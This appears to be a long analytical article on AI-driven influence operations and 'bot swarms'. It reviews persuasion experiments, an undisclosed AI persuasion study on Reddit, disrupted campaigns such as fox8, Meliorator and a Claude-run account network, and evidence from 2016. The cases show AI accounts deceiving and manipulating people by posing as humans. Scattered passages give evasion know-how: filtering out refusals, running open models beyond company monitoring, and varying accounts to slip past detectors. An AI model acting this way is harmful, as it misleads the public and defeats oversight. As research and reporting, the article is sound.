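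Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the comments, and for one part of the analysis its labels closely matched those of two human raters. They write that the AI accounts claimed authority and disagreed far more than human commenters do, but their figures for humans come from earlier studies, not from the same threads. They also can't say whether the false identities helped, because the released comments don't show which version of the system wrote them.

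The experiment's 1,532 AI comments appeared in 1,515 different threads, so a discussion almost never had more than one. The experiment therefore tested whether a single persuasive stranger can change someone's mind, and did not test the effect of many fake accounts acting together.

The experiment did show that AI accounts can pass as people in a community whose members read comments closely. According to the draft, no user suggested that the comments came from AI, and the accounts collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation. But a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live, for *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers revealed the experiment. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person or a program* reports that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts.

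### Why the Reddit study remains unpublished

The researchers did not ask the users, the moderators or Reddit for permission, and they knew that the community banned AI-generated comments. They told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it, and that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible.

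The researchers' instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding.

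The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended the project, saying it yielded important insights and the risks were minimal. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then apologized more fully, promised not to publish and said they had permanently stopped using the data. The university said its committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

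The paper has therefore not been peer reviewed, and the draft leaves out much of what a reviewer would want to check, so the 18% figure is weak evidence. The experiment is still useful as a rare case where the audience was neither paid nor aware of the experiment. Another university is unlikely to approve a repeat.

### Conversations about politics

Studies with paid volunteers measure opinions more directly. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. In December 2025, *Science* and *Nature* each published a larger study of political persuasion.

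For their *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants in the main group rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model that tried to persuade them of it. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. A model's effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, so an effect of 10 points could mean an average of 60 in the main group and 50 in the control group.

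The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, had an effect of 11.8 points. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month after they had talked to an earlier version, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

In the *Nature* study by Hause Lin and colleagues, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The conversations raised support for the model's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. People who had opposed the candidate moved more than existing supporters. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six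 minutes with the pro-Harris model.

Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland and found larger effects there, according to Scientific American. The largest effect was among about 500 people in Massachusetts, who moved by more than 10 points after discussing a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs.

Chatbots shifted opinion by 2 or 3 points on a presidential candidate and by 10 or more on a ballot proposal, probably because fewer people had settled views on the proposal, not because the chatbots were better. By late 2024, most Americans had heard a great deal about Trump and made up their minds, while probably few people in Massachusetts had thought much about psychedelics. This fits the doubts about applying the naming experiments to politics. A swarm would probably change more minds in a planning dispute or an obscure referendum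 than in a presidential race.

Even 2 or 3 points is a large effect for a campaign. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. The two measures aren't directly comparable, though, because someone's support for a candidate can rise from 20 to 23 and they can still vote against that candidate.

### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues tested which instructions made the models most persuasive. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence had the largest average effect, 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to ask sympathetic questions and listen, did worse than this basic instruction.

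Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasion. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own, but it recurred when they changed the model, its training and its instructions.

| Change to the model | Average gain in persuasive effect |
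|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best (open models) | 2.3 points |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 points |

The method in the third row has the most bearing on who could run a swarm. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a much larger commercial model. An operator could therefore avoid companies whose models refuse such work or whose staff look for abuse.

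More persuasive settings tended to produce less accurate claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since in one test a model told to make information up became no more persuasive. Lin and colleagues also found that most of their models' claims were accurate, though models supporting right-wing candidates made less accurate claims. Rand, a senior author of both studies, told AIhub that "arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission" (*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026).

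The small gain from personal information is consistent with the Reddit result. It also weakens one reason given for fearing swarms, which is that AI can tailor each message to its reader. Tailoring might still help a swarm choose whom to approach or what to talk about, but it seems to add little once an argument has started.

### The same arguments in shorter messages

A chatbot that writes several paragraphs at a time is not much like a social media account. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether this difference matters. In four experiments with 6,923 participants, they compared AI with human persuaders without telling participants which they were talking to.

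The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for a second round after the researchers let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Effect on agreement, compared with a non-political chat |
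|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI with human-length messages at human speed | About 9.7 points |
| AI without restrictions | About 13 to 14 points |

The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

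An account that replied to every post with 300 words in under a second would be recognisable as automated, so a swarm's operator would have to use something like the restricted version. But that version was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and an operator can run thousands of copies. Some communities also seem to tolerate longer messages, since half of the Reddit comments that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed had 226 words or more.

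AI also persuaded people to donate small amounts of money. Participants in the last experiment could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and a conversation with a human fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. The fundraisers came from a company that had collected for the same charity for years.

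The effects faded. Among participants in the first three experiments who answered a second survey after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers gave its participants another £1 and could no longer detect any effect on how much they donated.

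### One account or many

In all of these experiments, each person dealt with one persuader at a time. The experiments are good evidence that AI can argue well, but the argument about swarms is mostly about the impression that everybody already agrees.

The finding about claims suggests one way more accounts could help persuade people without social proof. If people respond to the number of arguments they hear, ten accounts that each make four claims might be as persuasive as one account that makes forty, and look far more natural. An experiment to isolate social proof would have to keep the arguments the same and change only the number of accounts.

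In the 2024 study *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Tianqi Song and colleagues had participants discuss social issues with either one AI agent or several, keeping the content of the conversation the same. People who talked to several agents felt more pressure to agree and moved further towards the agents' position. So several agents can be more persuasive than one, at least in a chat where all the other voices are on the same side. A Facebook group differs because it also contains real neighbours, some of whom will disagree.

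Fake approval can influence people even without any argument. In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave a single fake upvote to randomly chosen comments on a news site. Later readers tended to upvote those comments too, and their final ratings were about 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect because other readers corrected them. But upvoting takes little effort and doesn't commit the reader to anything, so this experiment is closer to the naming game than to a change of political opinion.

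Hiding that accounts are AI may matter mainly because it makes their agreement look like agreement among many people. Participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and it still did (Nature Asia, 2025). Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A single good argument may therefore lose little persuasive force when readers know that a machine wrote it. Fifty accounts that agree with each other would lose a great deal, because their agreement is impressive only if readers believe they are fifty different people.

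### Getting people to read

The participants in the persuasion studies had agreed to take part and were paid. In the 2026 experiments, the median conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes. Few people will spend that long arguing about politics with a stranger online, and those who do may not be typical.

Posts in a feed take less attention than a conversation, but they can still persuade people who read them. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message from the AI instead of talking to it. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive, which means the message alone shifted views by about 7 points. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, also found that written messages from AI can shift views on policy. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion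 using AI*, found no clear advantage for conversation over a generic message, but a study without a very large sample could easily miss a 3-point gap like the one Hackenburg and colleagues found.

A swarm's effect on a community's average opinion depends heavily on how many people it reaches. Suppose a swarm in a town of 10,000 people draws 200 of them into long conversations about the wind farm, and each moves by 13 points. The town's average opinion then moves by about a quarter of a point. If the effect fades as it did in the follow-up survey, less than a twentieth of a point remains ten months later. The effect could be larger if the 200 persuade their friends, and a vote could take place before it fades.

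Multiplying SimSoM's share of fake posts in people's feeds by the effects in these experiments would give a wrong estimate of how much fake accounts change people's minds, because someone who scrolls past 15 posts gives each of them far less attention than a paid participant gives to one.

A swarm's accounts could also return to the same people every week, which the experiments did not include. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect. But the people targeted would also hear from family, newspapers and opposing campaigners, who may have AI accounts of their own, whereas in the experiments only the participant argued back.

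## What has been seen on real platforms

Operators of fake accounts already use AI, mostly to write posts and invent people. It is less clear whether any of them have let AI run a whole campaign. In October 2026, Walulya and 14 co-authors wrote that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous AI swarms running influence operations at scale. Two of the co-authors, Schroeder and Kunst, had led the warning in *Science* nine months earlier, so they had good reason to cite such a case if they knew of one. But the paper is an analysis of future risks in Mali and Ethiopia, not a survey of known campaigns.

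Walulya and colleagues rank the possible uses of AI in four levels. The company that wants to stop a wind farm could use AI at any of these levels.

1. AI-assisted content. An employee asks a chatbot for thirty complaints about turbine noise and posts them.
2. Coordinated personas. The retired teacher, the birdwatcher and the young father each have their own account and style, but the employee still largely directs what they do.
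3. Adaptive campaigns. The software notices that posts about house prices get the most replies and moves more accounts to that subject, with little supervision.
4. Goal-revising swarms. The software concludes that the residents won't budge and decides to work on the councillors instead.

The fourth level is speculative. A real operation can fall between levels because it can have swarm-like properties to varying degrees. Walulya and colleagues expect operations that mix people and AI to appear before fully autonomous ones, since people can supply local knowledge, real accounts and an established reputation.

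In February, however, Menczer claimed in an article that Stuff republished that such tactics were already in use. The only real operation he describes there is fox8, a network of cryptocurrency bots, so his claim depends on what those bots were doing.

### The fox8 network

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found the bots because the operator was careless. When ChatGPT refused a request, it often began its answer with a phrase such as "as an AI language model", and some bots posted these refusals as ordinary tweets. The researchers searched Twitter for the phrase and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts between October 2022 and April 2023.

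In a sample of 100 of these accounts, the researchers judged that 76 probably belonged to people who were sharing text ChatGPT had written. But some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news. The sites copied articles from real publishers and prompted visitors to install suspicious software. The researchers then collected all 1,140 accounts that had linked to any of the three.

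These accounts used stolen selfies, posted mostly about cryptocurrency, and followed, answered and retweeted one another. ChatGPT wrote posts and replies for them but doesn't seem to have controlled them. Yang and Menczer suspect that a single set of probabilities determined how often each account posted, replied or retweeted. That puts fox8 at about the second level of the ladder and makes its bots more like SimSoM's simulated accounts, which also follow fixed probabilities, than like an AI swarm.

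In February 2026 Menczer wrote that the bots had tricked X's recommendation algorithm and "accumulated significant numbers of followers and influence". The 2023 paper reports more modest numbers, with an average of 74 followers per bot, about 14 of them other fox8 bots. Yang and Menczer counted followers, posts and links but did not measure how many people saw the posts or fell for a scam.

Menczer's claim and the October finding are therefore about different things. Fox8 shows that by 2023 somebody was using a language model to run a thousand fake accounts that chatted with each other and with real users. It does not show that software chose its own tactics, or that a swarm made a political opinion look popular.

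Fox8 is also unlikely to be typical. A competent operator could delete refusals with a simple keyword filter, or use a model that doesn't refuse. Yang and Menczer call the network "likely the tip of the iceberg", which is plausible, but the number of undetected networks is unknown.

### The Russian bot farm

People often cite another case as proof that swarms exist. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst describe swarms that coordinate fleets of personas, and then write, "This is not hypothetical". Their example is a network of 968 accounts on X that the U.S. Department of Justice announced it had disrupted (*Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners*, 2024).

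According to the department, a deputy editor-in-chief at the Russian state broadcaster RT organised the software's development in 2022. In early 2023, with the Kremlin's approval and money, an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a private organisation whose members had access to the software. Many of the accounts posed as Americans. One, "Ricardo Abbott" of Minneapolis, posted a video of Vladimir Putin describing parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania as gifts from Russian forces. The department seized two internet domains that the operators had used to register accounts, and X suspended the accounts that were still active.

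The software, called Meliorator, was less advanced than the comparison with swarms suggests. The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), written with agencies in Canada and the Netherlands, describes a control panel with tabs for "souls" and "thoughts". A soul was a fake identity. The operator chose a type of person, and the software filled in the location, politics and life story. A thought was an automated scenario that made one or more souls like, share, repost or comment.

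There were three kinds of account. The first had full profiles with AI-generated photos and did most of the posting. The second had almost empty profiles and was used to like content. The third was built from data gathered online and was meant to look most like a real person, attract followers and repeat what the others had posted.

Meliorator could answer direct messages but generally didn't, because someone would then have had to reply in real time. A swarm is supposed to be dangerous because it can hold thousands of conversations at once. The bot farm belongs on the second level, and neither the FBI nor the Department of Justice reported how many Americans saw its posts or what effect they had.

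Marcus and colleagues also point to two companies. Doublespeed advertises a way to "orchestrate actions on thousands of social accounts". Documents released by a Vanderbilt University institute describe GoLaxy as an influence machine that profiles people and uses AI personas. This is good evidence that businesses want to build or sell such systems, but much weaker evidence of what the systems have done, because an advertisement is a poor guide to how well a product works.

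### A model that decided when to comment

An operation that Anthropic shut down in 2025 was smaller than the Russian farm but gave AI a bigger role. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), a commercial operator used the company's model, Claude, to manage more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Each account had a persona with its own political alignment. Claude decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore other users' posts, and wrote the comments in the appropriate language.

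This seems to fall between the second and third levels. Claude made choices that a person or a fixed script had made in earlier networks. But Anthropic's summary doesn't mention Claude learning which comments worked or moving accounts to a more promising target. A person still chose the clients, narratives and goals.

The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, but their audience may have been smaller, because a bot can engage with a stranger's post by leaving a comment that nobody reads. None of the content went viral. That doesn't seem to have mattered to the operator, whose strategy was to promote moderate political views through long-term engagement. Of all the cases here, this is probably the closest to a patient attempt at infiltration, but nobody knows whether the real users came to trust the personas.

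### AI as a writer and programmer

OpenAI and Anthropic described more operations in 2026, most of which used AI for more ordinary tasks. The four in the table come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

| Operation | What the AI did | Where the content appeared | Reach | Source |
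|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political articles for hire, run by a French advertising agency | Wrote or rewrote articles in about 20 languages | About 70 fake news sites, 70 matching X accounts and over 250 commenting accounts | Mostly little visible engagement | Anthropic |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia, sold by an Istanbul company | Helped build the voter-targeting system and the software that ran the accounts | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | No evidence of spread to real communities | Anthropic |
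| Chinese campaign against US data centres | Wrote comments, drew comic strips and supplied code to automate logins | X accounts posing as Americans | No evidence of meaningful spread beyond its own activity | OpenAI |
| Russian promotion of a fake think tank | Wrote posts and replies | X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram | Few views per post, but 10,000–20,000 followers for typical Telegram channels | OpenAI |

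An operation with more accounts is not necessarily more sophisticated. The Malaysian platform had about ten times as many accounts as the one in which Claude chose when to comment, but much of its work was simply inflating engagement counts. Customers could set how many artificial views a target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for a million on the prime minister's account. The platform's dashboards showed millions of likes and views for a senior official, but Anthropic could not verify these figures, and the platform had an obvious reason to exaggerate them to its customers.

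Both companies grade operations from one to six on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution. An operation scores higher as its content spreads across platforms and reaches real audiences. The French and Malaysian operations scored two, and the fake think tank barely reached three. A second Chinese campaign in OpenAI's June report, which criticised US tariffs and technology policy, scored one. The scale measures how far content spreads, so even a high score is not evidence that anyone changed their mind.

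One of Anthropic's cases scored four. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce pro-Russian material for a radio station that broadcast it every day. The station already had listeners, so the operator didn't need to build an audience. Anthropic found that operations that used state media in this way had the widest real reach.

OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) that some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. This fits SimSoM's result that content matters less than having an audience, although the gap could also be luck.

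Operators seem to know they need followers. The people behind the data-centre campaign asked ChatGPT to polish a work report about Facebook. The report recommended building trustworthy everyday personas, starting with lifestyle content, and keeping backup accounts. The fake think tank replied to real Substack users on various topics and typically asked them to follow its channel. Another operator copied a real activist's account to talk with his contacts inside Iran. This was infiltration in the everyday sense, and it exploited trust the activist had already earned.

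Fake accounts that seek followers do not always get them. In the Chinese campaign about tariffs, a group of accounts that OpenAI checked had few or no followers.

The companies' reports are not a fair sample of what operators do. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, so typical misuse is probably more routine. The companies also sometimes stop an operation before it has time to find an audience, which makes the lack of engagement less reassuring. Each company can see only how people use its own models. OpenAI noted that China's strategy emphasises Chinese models that operators run on their own computers, where American companies cannot monitor them.

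### The 2026 US midterms

In mid-October 2026, before the US midterm elections on 3 November, Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of false posts about Democrats, according to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). The posts began appearing on X in early September and included AI-made clips in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher seemed to attack the party.

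AI generated the celebrities, but the bots reportedly did the older job of inflating view counts, which requires no personality, memory or skill in argument. In SimSoM's terms, this is closer to flooding than to infiltration, since it makes content look more popular without anyone following a fake account. It might also be an easy way to create social proof, because a video with two million views looks like something other people care about. But inflating views also makes the real audience hard to measure, since an unknown share of the views came from bots.

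The night before the vote in the Georgia governor's race, WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reported an analysis of the race by Cyabra, a company that looks for online manipulation. Cyabra said that in some periods, including the week of a debate, up to one in four replies on X came from accounts it classified as inauthentic. Hundreds of accounts also showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of each other and joining the same conversations.

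The one-in-four figure is a peak, not an average, and it is a share of replies, so a few very busy accounts could have produced much of it. People watching the same debate also tend to post at the same moment, so timing is an ambiguous clue. WSB-TV did not explain how Cyabra decided that an account was inauthentic or how often it gets this wrong. Cyabra could not tell who ran the accounts, which country they were in, or why they attacked both candidates.

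The fox8 study shows how badly such estimates can go wrong. Yang and Menczer found a cut-off score for AI-written text that separated their bots from human accounts fairly well. It flagged 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts as bots, but when they checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, only a few looked suspicious. Some real people had received high scores for tweets as short as "thank you". Cyabra's method may be much better, but outsiders can't tell without an error rate, so its figure justifies investigating the Georgia accounts but doesn't establish how many were fake.

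Marcus and colleagues cite a figure with a similar problem, that about one in five accounts or posts in conversations about major events were automated. Automated accounts include ones that openly post weather warnings or football scores, so the share that pose as independent people could be far smaller.

Both midterm reports came out before the votes were counted, and both describe what accounts did, not how voters responded.

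### What happened to people who saw Russian posts in 2016

Better evidence about effects comes from an older campaign. Before the 2016 US presidential election, staff at Russia's Internet Research Agency ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues tested whether people whose feeds contained more posts from these accounts changed their opinions more than others did (*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, 2023).

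The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users three times, from April 2016 until shortly before the November election, and asked them afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected about 1.2 billion posts, covering the eight months before the election, from all the accounts these people followed. They searched these for posts from accounts that Twitter had linked to foreign influence campaigns.

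They found 786,634, or about one post in every 1,500. The rough calculation for SimSoM's default setting gives a fake share of around 5% of the average feed, about 75 times as high. The simulation's settings are therefore far from the average American's feed during the best-known influence campaign of the past decade. This doesn't make the simulation wrong, because Truong and colleagues deliberately chose a vulnerable community, and Twitter may have missed some fake accounts.

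Exposure was also much more uneven than the average suggests. About 1% of the respondents, or 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. By a rough calculation, each of those 15 people had more than a hundred Russian posts a day in their feed, while the typical respondent had none in the last month of the campaign.

The fake accounts were just as unequal, with about 1% of them producing 89% of the Russian posts in people's feeds. SimSoM instead gives every fake account roughly the same number of real followers. Much as in the simulation, most people saw the Russian posts because an ordinary account they followed had retweeted them, rather than because they followed a Russian account.

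To look for an effect, Eady and colleagues compared each person's views before the campaign with the same person's views at the end. In simplified form, they fitted the equation

change in opinion = a + b × log(exposures + 1)

The number b shows whether people with more exposure changed more. Because of the logarithm, going from 9 exposures to 99 counts as much as going from 99 to 999. Comparing people with their earlier selves removes the influence of anything fixed about them, such as where they grew up.

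The researchers applied this to eight policy issues, including the proposed wall on the Mexican border, and to people's general political ideology. They also tested whether people came to see the two candidates as further apart, and whether they switched candidates. One measure of voting included people who had abandoned their preferred candidate for a third party or stayed at home. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and any of these outcomes.

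### How much the 2016 result rules out

The study is strong evidence against a large effect, but it could have missed a small one. The researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary) for 17 of 18 measures of opinion and polarisation. Field experiments on targeted political advertising have found effects of about 0.01 standard deviations, one twentieth of that limit.

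The estimate for voting is also imprecise. Exposure to Russian posts was associated with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in the vote for Trump, and the 90% interval ran from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, and Michigan and Pennsylvania by less. So the voting estimate alone doesn't rule out a shift as large as the margins that decided the election.

Eady and colleagues rely instead on who saw the Russian posts and how many they saw. Strong Republicans saw about nine times as many as Democrats or independents did, and most of them probably supported Trump already. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians, so the Russian posts are unlikely to have mattered much.

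The researchers also could not assign exposure at random, so people with many Russian posts in their feeds may have differed from others in ways that hid a real effect or created a false one. They knew which posts could have appeared in a person's feed but not which ones the person read. They studied only Twitter, so the result doesn't cover Facebook or the hacking of politicians' emails. They suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, and so damaging their trust in elections.

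### Would an AI campaign do better?

An AI campaign could differ from the Russian one in important ways. Most of the Russian posts were just items in a feed, whereas an AI account can argue with one person for as long as they keep replying, and experiments have found conversation more persuasive than a written message. An AI campaign could also seek out undecided people instead of strong Republicans, and choose a subject on which opinions are less settled than they are on Donald Trump.

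The design of the 2016 study is also badly suited to detecting synthetic consensus. Suppose fake accounts convince half of a town that everybody opposes the wind farm, and those people repeat it to their neighbours, who change their minds too without seeing a fake post. Exposed and unexposed residents would then have shifted by the same amount, and b would be close to zero even though the campaign had worked.

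However, the Russians' main problem was getting the attention of people they could persuade, not finding enough writers. Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one of the Russians' posts in their feeds, but the posts competed with everything else there and mostly reached people who needed no persuading. AI makes posts cheaper to write, but it doesn't give people more time to read them. The operations that OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2025 and 2026 mostly had the same problem.

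The 2016 result is therefore a good reason not to treat millions of views as proof of influence. It is much weaker evidence about accounts that spend months befriending users, and Eady and colleagues urge caution in applying it to future campaigns.

### What outsiders can no longer see

Researchers would struggle to repeat either the fox8 study or the 2016 study today. Yang and Menczer used Twitter's search tools for researchers. Eady and colleagues needed data on whom people followed and what those accounts posted, as well as the list of foreign accounts that Twitter published. Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023, and Yang and Menczer warned at the time that finding new networks like fox8 might become impossible. Menczer wrote in February 2026 that researchers no longer had the data to detect and monitor this kind of manipulation, and that the US government had dismantled programmes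 to combat it and cut research funding.

Most of what the public now learns comes from organisations that each see only part of an operation. An AI company can read the operator's instructions but usually can't see who read the resulting posts. Police who seize a server can study the software. A detection company can collect public replies but can't see who writes them. The platform is best placed to connect an account to its operator and its audience, but Marcus and colleagues complain that outsiders have to trust what the platforms report. Olejnik and colleagues add that with such fragmented data, the important signs may become clear only after a campaign has ended.

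This also affects how to interpret the October finding of no clear evidence of autonomous swarms, because the known cases are mostly those in which someone made a mistake, used an American company's model or attracted a government's attention. An operator who ran an open model on private computers and filtered out its refusals would avoid the first two ways of being discovered. Such a campaign would still be hard to hide completely at a national scale, because it would need many accounts. But a dozen AI accounts posing as residents in one town's Facebook group could easily go unnoticed, and according to models of committed minorities, fake accounts would also have the best chance of success in small communities.

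## The warning in Science and the objections to it

In January 2026, Schroeder and 21 colleagues warned in *Science* that AI might soon harm democracy. They argued that language models can now plan, remember and work together, so fake accounts will become harder to tell from people. Real users will then misjudge what others think, and elections and public debate will suffer. The evidence is strongest for the first step of this argument and weaker for the later ones. In setting out the harms, the paper gives references for only two, though the preprint cites more.

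### Five advances over older botnets

The first advance is coordination without a script. Investigators of older botnets could look for the person or server issuing commands. Schroeder and colleagues expect that groups of AI agents might instead develop their own norms and divide up the work, so investigators would have to understand how the group behaves. They cite the experiment in which Ashery and colleagues' agents settled on a shared letter, a much simpler task than running a campaign. Schroeder and colleagues also note that such a group could suddenly drop the rules its designers gave it. That would be a problem for the operator too, since the swarm may stop doing its job.

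Second, agents could use software that maps who follows whom, pick out communities that look vulnerable, and tailor their approach to each one. The cited simulation, SimSoM, assumes that fake accounts win followers and doesn't test whether they can. The Zurich experiment on Reddit is better evidence, because its AI accounts passed as ordinary members for months, but they answered individual posts and did not try to build a following.

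The third advance is human-like variety. Detection systems generally look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, such as fifty that post the same sentence within a minute. A swarm can give each account its own slang, photo and posting times, but this variety isn't automatic. In the University of Southern California simulation, the AI operators' posts were much more alike than ordinary users', so a detector could have picked them out. To avoid this, an operator would have to mix models or write very different instructions for each account.

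Fourth, swarms could improve themselves through A/B tests, which show two versions of a message to different people and keep the one that does better. Schroeder and colleagues imagine swarms running millions of small tests and spreading the winners at machine speed. However, each test needs an audience. A common rule of thumb for the number of views each version needs is

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

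where p is the average share of viewers who like the post and d is the difference the operator wants to detect. Telling a post that 1.2% of viewers like from one that 1% like takes about 43,500 views of each version. A million such tests would need 87 billion views. Large differences are much easier to find, and about 2,400 views of each version are enough to tell 2% from 1%. Still, a swarm whose posts get a few dozen views each will learn slowly, however fast its software runs. It will also be learning what people like, which may not be what changes their minds.

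The last advance is constant presence. People who run fake accounts need rest and have to be paid, while software can stay in a community for years. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that this long presence could gradually change the community's language, symbols and identity. This is plausible, but the persuasion experiments mostly tested a single conversation, so they don't measure the effects of a year of contact.

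### A false majority

The main harm the article describes is synthetic consensus, the false appearance of wide agreement. Swarms could plant the same story in communities that normally disagree, so that it seems to have support across the political divide. In the wind farm dispute, for example, fake conservatives could complain about property rights and fake environmentalists about birds. A resident might discount either group alone but be impressed that both oppose the project.

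Agreement of this kind also damages the wisdom of crowds, which depends on people making their own judgments. Suppose 40 residents each guess how much the turbines would lower house prices, and the true answer is 5%. A typical guess is off by 10 percentage points, some too high and others too low. If the residents guess independently, most of these errors cancel, and the average is typically off by only 10/√40, or about 1.6 points.

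Now suppose the residents' average is exactly right, and a swarm adds 60 accounts that all claim, in different words, that prices will fall by 25%. The average of all 100 voices is

(40 × 5 + 60 × 25) / 100 = 17%

A reader who believes these are 100 independent people would expect the average to be off by about 1 point (10/√100), but it is off by 12.

Voices can lose much of their value even if nobody is lying. If ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, then n people provide as much information as

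n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones.

| Number of voices | Worth if ρ = 0 | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 | Worth if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1 |

With a correlation of only 0.1 between them, a thousand people count for fewer than ten independent ones. A thousand accounts that repeat one operator's claim have a correlation of 1, so they count as a single dishonest person.

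Real residents are not independent either, because they read the same local paper and talk to each other. At a correlation of 0.1, the 40 residents are worth about eight independent people. Schroeder and colleagues accept that social influence had already weakened this independence, so a swarm would make an existing problem worse. The argument also applies best to questions with a correct answer. Whether the town should want a wind farm has no correct answer, and the danger in that case is that residents misjudge what their neighbours want.

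### Divided communities, polluted training data and harassment

A swarm could also keep groups apart by telling each one different misleading stories in that group's own style. Schroeder and his co-authors suggest in the preprint that the effects could spread to people two or three social connections away from anyone who talked to a bot. But messages tailored to the individual were only slightly more persuasive than generic ones in the experiments on chatbots.

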